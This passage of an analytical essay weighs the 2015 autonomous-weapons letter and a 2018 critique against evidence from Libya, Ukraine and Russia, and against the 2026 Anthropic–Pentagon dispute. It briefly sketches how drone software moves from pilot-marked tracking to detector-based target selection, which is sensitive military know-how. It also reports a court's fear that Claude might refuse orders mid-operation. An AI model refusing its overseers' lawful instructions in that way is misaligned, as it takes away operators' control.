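It is less clear which weapons the 2015 letter was about. Ganascia and colleagues noticed that its definition is a shortened version of the one in the 2012 US directive. It leaves out the part that includes weapons a person supervises and can override, such as a warship's Phalanx gun, which navies had used since the 1980s. A week after the letter, Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* asked how a ban would treat the Phalanx or a radar-hunting drone. If the letter's claim covers such weapons, it was already out of date when it was published. It was a prediction only for the signatories' own example, small armed drones that search for people who meet set criteria.

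The letter's deadline is also loose. Taken literally, "years, not decades" runs until about 2035. The 2018 critics quoted it as "feasible within a few years", which isn't the letter's wording and suggests a date closer to 2020. They could fairly have objected instead that a forecast with a twenty-year window is hard to refute.

### What the critics got right

Ganascia and his co-authors were right to complain that the letter did not specify its targeting criteria. It would have helped to add a sentence saying, for example, that drones would soon be able to recognise a truck but not tell whether its driver was a civilian.

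They also pointed out that the letter never mentions how hard it is to formalise distinction and proportionality, although this would have strengthened its case. A weapon that armies can soon deploy but can't make lawful is a better candidate for a ban than one that is merely cheap or inaccurate. The 2013 signatories had used the legal part of this argument.

The critics didn't consider why the later letter might have left it out. One possible reason is that an argument based on what machines can't do gets weaker as machines improve. If the only objection to a robot is that it mistakes farmers for fighters, the objection no longer applies once a robot can tell them apart. Better accuracy wouldn't remove the fear of an arms race, since more accurate weapons would probably sell better.

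### The American "moratorium"

The critics also gave two non-mathematical reasons for thinking the threat remote. They wrote that the US Defense Department had decided in 2012 on a ten-year moratorium on the development and use of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and that states weren't racing to deploy offensive ones.

The 2012 directive of the Department of Defense contains no such moratorium. It allows semi-autonomous weapons to use lethal force. It allows supervised autonomous weapons to defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, provided that they don't select people as targets. Other autonomous weapons may use non-lethal means, such as jamming, against equipment. Anything else needs senior officials' approval twice, as under the 2023 version. Leaving aside the approvals that every weapon needs, the rule is

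allowed(*w*) ↔ inListedGroup(*w*) or approvedTwice(*w*)

A moratorium would not include the second alternative. The ten-year limit applied to the document itself, which was to expire in November 2022 unless officials renewed it. The Department of Defense (2012) text, as amended in May 2017, was in force when the critics wrote and still allowed both kinds of weapon to be approved.

The mistake may have come from Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), which called the directive "in effect a moratorium" on *fully* autonomous weapons, with waivers. That reading treats the limit to non-lethal force as the rule and senior approval as the exception. Gubrud (2012), in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, read the same text as a presumption that the United States would develop and use the weapons. Which reading is better depends on how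 often officials grant approval, which the directive can't settle. Neither reading extends to semi-autonomous weapons, and the critics left out the waivers altogether. Nobody calls the 2023 replacement a ten-year ban, although it is also valid for up to ten years, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

Even a real moratorium would have been weak evidence for the critics' forecast, because a government can choose to postpone a weapon that engineers are able to build. An American policy also didn't bind Türkiye, Russia or Ukraine.

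The claim that states weren't racing was easier to defend in 2018 than it is now. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to deploy thousands of drones within two years, and reports that China and Russia planned to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. Human Rights Watch (2026) quotes a Pentagon memo from January 2026 that calls for "Military AI Dominance". These plans look like the AI arms race that the 2015 signatories wanted to prevent, though they don't prove a race to take people out of targeting, because they cover much besides weapons that choose their own targets.

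### Libya, 2020

The most discussed report of an autonomous attack comes from the Libyan civil war. In March 2020 forces of the UN-backed government, using Turkish weapons, began to drive back troops loyal to Khalifa Haftar. A year later a UN panel of experts wrote that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Kargu-2 is a Turkish quadcopter that dives into its target and explodes. According to the panel, the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

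*Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová, includes the relevant paragraphs and an article from The Verge in which specialists disagreed about them. The panel described what the weapons could do without a link, but not whether anyone had cut the link during an attack. The panel's use of "or" also makes it unclear which weapon hit which convoy. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) noted that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons killed anyone. The panel did mention "significant casualties", which The Verge described as losses among Haftar's forces in general, but the panel was referring to losses of his Pantsir air-defence systems.

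The panel's account of the attack gives no criterion by which a Kargu-2 would have picked a target. The manufacturer, STM, advertised machine learning that worked against stationary or moving targets such as vehicles and people. It later denied that the drone could strike autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. Simmons-Edler and colleagues go further than the panel, saying that the Kargu-2 can identify particular people by their faces and attack them without an operator, and that it was deployed in Libya. Both claims could be true even if no autonomous attack took place. Facial recognition would also have been poorly suited to pursuing a convoy, because it would have required photographs of the drivers.

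Zachary Kallenborn, a drone analyst, thought the panel's wording heavily implied that the drones had used machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that the Kargu-2 is suited to autonomous use but said we don't know whether anyone used it that way. Kallenborn said that a Kargu-2 looks the same whether or not it is operating autonomously. Wreckage or film of the dive would therefore not help show which mode was used; only the drone's records or its operators could settle that.

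Even if a Kargu-2 did choose its target in Libya, on STM's description it would have recognised only a vehicle or a human body. Whoever launched it would have had to assume that the people in the column were Haftar's fighters and not, say, civilian drivers, and that nobody was trying to surrender. That person would have been responsible for those assumptions.

### Ukraine and Russia

Jamming is a common reason for automating the end of an attack in Ukraine. A pilot steers a small drone by video, and as it nears the target the enemy's jammers may break the connection. To get round this, the pilot marks a vehicle on the screen while the picture is still good. In its simplest form, the software then follows the vehicle by finding, in each new picture, the patch that most resembles the marked one:

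patch(*t* + 1) = the patch *q* with the highest similarity(*q*, patch(*t*))

The formula contains no description of a tank, so the drone would follow a tractor or a haystack equally well. In the critics' terms, the target is still an index, meaning a thing somebody has aimed at. By the usual definition, the drone isn't an autonomous weapon.

Russia's Lancet, a loitering munition, also tracks targets by itself. Simmons-Edler and colleagues take this from Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who described the Lancet as particularly hard to defend against. As an enemy general he isn't a neutral source, but he had good reason to find out what the weapon could do. His account of its tracking doesn't establish that a Lancet picks its own targets.

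In June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bombers on their airfields with small drones smuggled close by in lorries. The service said that when some drones lost their signal, software took over and flew them along a planned route to a designated aircraft. Here too people had chosen the targets, and a parked bomber is an unusually clear military objective. The service has not disclosed how many drones finished the attack this way.

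The Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist in 2023 that its Scout drone had already attacked without an operator, and that the software could recognise 64 types of Russian military object. Saker sells drones and so had a commercial interest in making these claims, but if they are true, the drone selected targets by class of equipment.

The change from tracking to choosing can be small. An engineer who already has a detector running on the drone replaces

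attack *x* → markedByPilot(*x*)

with

attack *x* → *f*<sub>*w*</sub>(picture of *x*) ≥ 0.9

This makes the shortage of confirmed cases weak evidence that engineers can't do it. An army may have the software and leave it switched off for good reason. Russia and Ukraine both use the Soviet-designed T-72 tank, so even a detector that recognises T-72s perfectly can't distinguish one side's from the other's by model alone.

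The Lancet also bears on an argument in the 2018 critique. The letter predicted that major powers would start an arms race and that the weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Ganascia and his co-authors thought these predictions were implausible together. They reasoned that if only rich states could afford the research, the weapons wouldn't soon be cheap enough for warlords. The nuclear arms race had indeed left only a few states with the bomb. But the Lancet's tracking runs on a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for civilian uses. The critics had also observed that civilian information technology was ahead of military technology, which is a reason to expect both an arms race and cheap copies.

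### Recognising a thing and judging a person

Simmons-Edler and colleagues count at least 24 models of loitering munition from 16 countries. From the specifications, they judge that more than a dozen could autonomously follow or attack individual people. They warn that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what the targeting software can do and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes in combat. In November 2026, A News made the same point about individual attacks.

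It helps to sort the reports by the question that the program has to answer:

| Question for the program | Reported example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is this the thing the pilot marked? | Lancet | Good, and it isn't target selection |
| Is this an enemy radar? | Harpy | Good, and decades old |
| Is this a Russian military vehicle? | Saker Scout | The maker's claim |
| Is there a person here? | Kargu-2 | The maker's description, then its denial of autonomous strikes |
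| Is it this particular person? | Kargu-2 | Simmons-Edler and colleagues' account of what it can do |
| Is the person a fighter, and is he surrendering? | None of these systems | No claim by a maker or an army |
| What does the person mean to do? | None of these systems | No claim by a maker or an army |

A weapon restricted to the upper rows still needs the lower ones. The Popular Science article imagines a swarm that hunts only enemy drones, finds them above a crowd and dives. The swarm has correctly recognised a class of object, but somebody still had to know that there was a crowd below.

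Overall assessments of the field differ because people apply different standards. In a 2021 statement that Rešlová reprints, the ICRC said that armies mostly used autonomous weapons against objects, for short periods, away from civilians and under close supervision. *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025) says that fully autonomous weapons "completely beyond human control" are largely a conceptual possibility. That standard is much stricter than requiring only that a weapon choose its target after launch. In November 2026, a joint statement from Human Rights Watch and two other groups cited growing reports that armies were testing and deploying autonomous weapons, but it named no system.

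### What AI companies and their staff said in 2026

Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, quarrelled publicly over the reliability of AI in weapons. Anthropic's contracts had never included use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called the partially autonomous weapons used in Ukraine vital to democracies, and thought that fully autonomous ones might one day be critical too. But he wrote that today's frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that without proper oversight such weapons couldn't be trusted to exercise the judgement of professional troops. He added that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer of joint research on reliability.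 In an interview clip that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he said the models had "a basic unpredictability" that remained unsolved.

This judgement covers large general-purpose models, not the small programs that keep a drone pointed at a truck, so it is compatible with everything in the table above. Amodei gave no error rates in the statement, so outsiders can't tell from it how far the models fall short. But he was arguing against his company's immediate commercial interest, which makes the claim more credible.

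The government's response was mostly about who should decide. Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said that the military did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement" (ClickOrlando, 2026). He also said that the department would not let any company dictate the terms of its operational decisions, according to *Pentagon’s Anthropic Request Is Simple, Common-Sense* (Salcedo, 2026). Common Dreams quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, as demanding "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. Neither official claimed in these statements that the models are reliable enough to choose targets.

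The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, gave SecurityWeek's readers a more interesting reason. He had put scenarios to Anthropic, such as a Chinese hypersonic missile and a drone swarm, and the company had offered an exception for each. Michael objected that he couldn't predict every use over the next twenty years. This is Suchman's point about orders, that nobody can list the cases in advance, turned against a company's terms of service. His solution was to insist on "all lawful use":

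permitted(use) ↔ lawful(use)

The rule covers every case only because it relies on the predicate that nobody has managed to reduce to criteria. Such rules are normal in contracts because lawyers and courts can apply them afterwards, but a weapon couldn't run one.

Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. Human Rights Watch said in March that the January memo had apparently removed the requirement that operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". If so, Parnell's assurance described only what the department wanted at the time and would not bind it later.

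In March the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that a Californian court struck down one designation in August as unlawful retaliation for the company's public statements, and that an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September by two votes to one. Anthropic has asked for a rehearing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic asks US appeals court to reconsider case over Pentagon decision*. Neither ruling depended on whether a model can select targets. But the Washington court found it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation and so cause deaths, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Both sides therefore appealed to unreliability, Amodei because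 he worried that a model might shoot the wrong people and the Pentagon because it worried that one might refuse orders.

In late February, Google and OpenAI employees sided with Anthropic in an open letter, "We will not be divided". It urged their leaders not to let their models be used for domestic mass surveillance or, as The Decoder quotes it, for "autonomously killing people without human oversight". The letter had more than 200 signatures when Axios published *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) and nearly 900 by 10 March, according to Fortune (2026), which also reported that Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware at OpenAI, had left over the controversy. In April, more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to refuse all classified military work because harmful uses, such as lethal autonomous weapons, could happen without their knowledge, according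 to ICT Business' *Google Employees Sign Letter Against Military AI Use*.

Google made its agreement with the Pentagon anyway. A similar revolt in 2018 had led the company to give up Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage (Fortune, 2026). The 2026 signatories assume that somebody could put these models into a weapon, and make no forecast about feasibility. They address employers, whereas the 2015 signatories wanted a ban.

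### The forecasts against the record

| Sense of "feasible" | By late 2026 | 2013 call | 2015 letter | 2018 critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody can field a drone that picks out vehicles or people by appearance | Very probably | Expected the trend | Right | Too pessimistic |
| A commander can use an autonomous weapon lawfully where she can vouch for what fits the profile | Yes, for some objects | Too doubtful | No claim | Too pessimistic |
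| A weapon can judge status and intention well enough for lawful use among civilians | No public evidence | Doubt stands | No claim | Right so far |

The top row is marked "very probably" because the parts exist and makers have advertised the combination, but no attack on a person has been confirmed. The signatories wrote that deployment was feasible, which requires only the capability, though someone who insists on a confirmed attack can call the letter's example unproven. If the panel was right about the Kargu-2, the capability arrived four years and eight months after the letter, which meets even the critics' tighter version of the deadline.

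Ganascia and his co-authors expected the formal difficulties to delay such weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". In the top row there was no such delay, because a drone that dives at a truck-shaped patch of pixels doesn't have to overcome those difficulties. They also wrote that technological developments would "very soon" belie some of the letter's claims, but developments have instead supported its claims about deployment. Their doubt about the bottom row has held up for eight years. That is not yet evidence of a permanent barrier, because armies have had little incentive to publish failed attempts and good reason to begin with tanks.

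A public trial in which a weapon distinguished deserters from attackers at 150 metres, while volunteers tried to fool it, would overturn the conclusion in the bottom row. The March 2020 flight records of a single Kargu-2 could settle the question in the top row.
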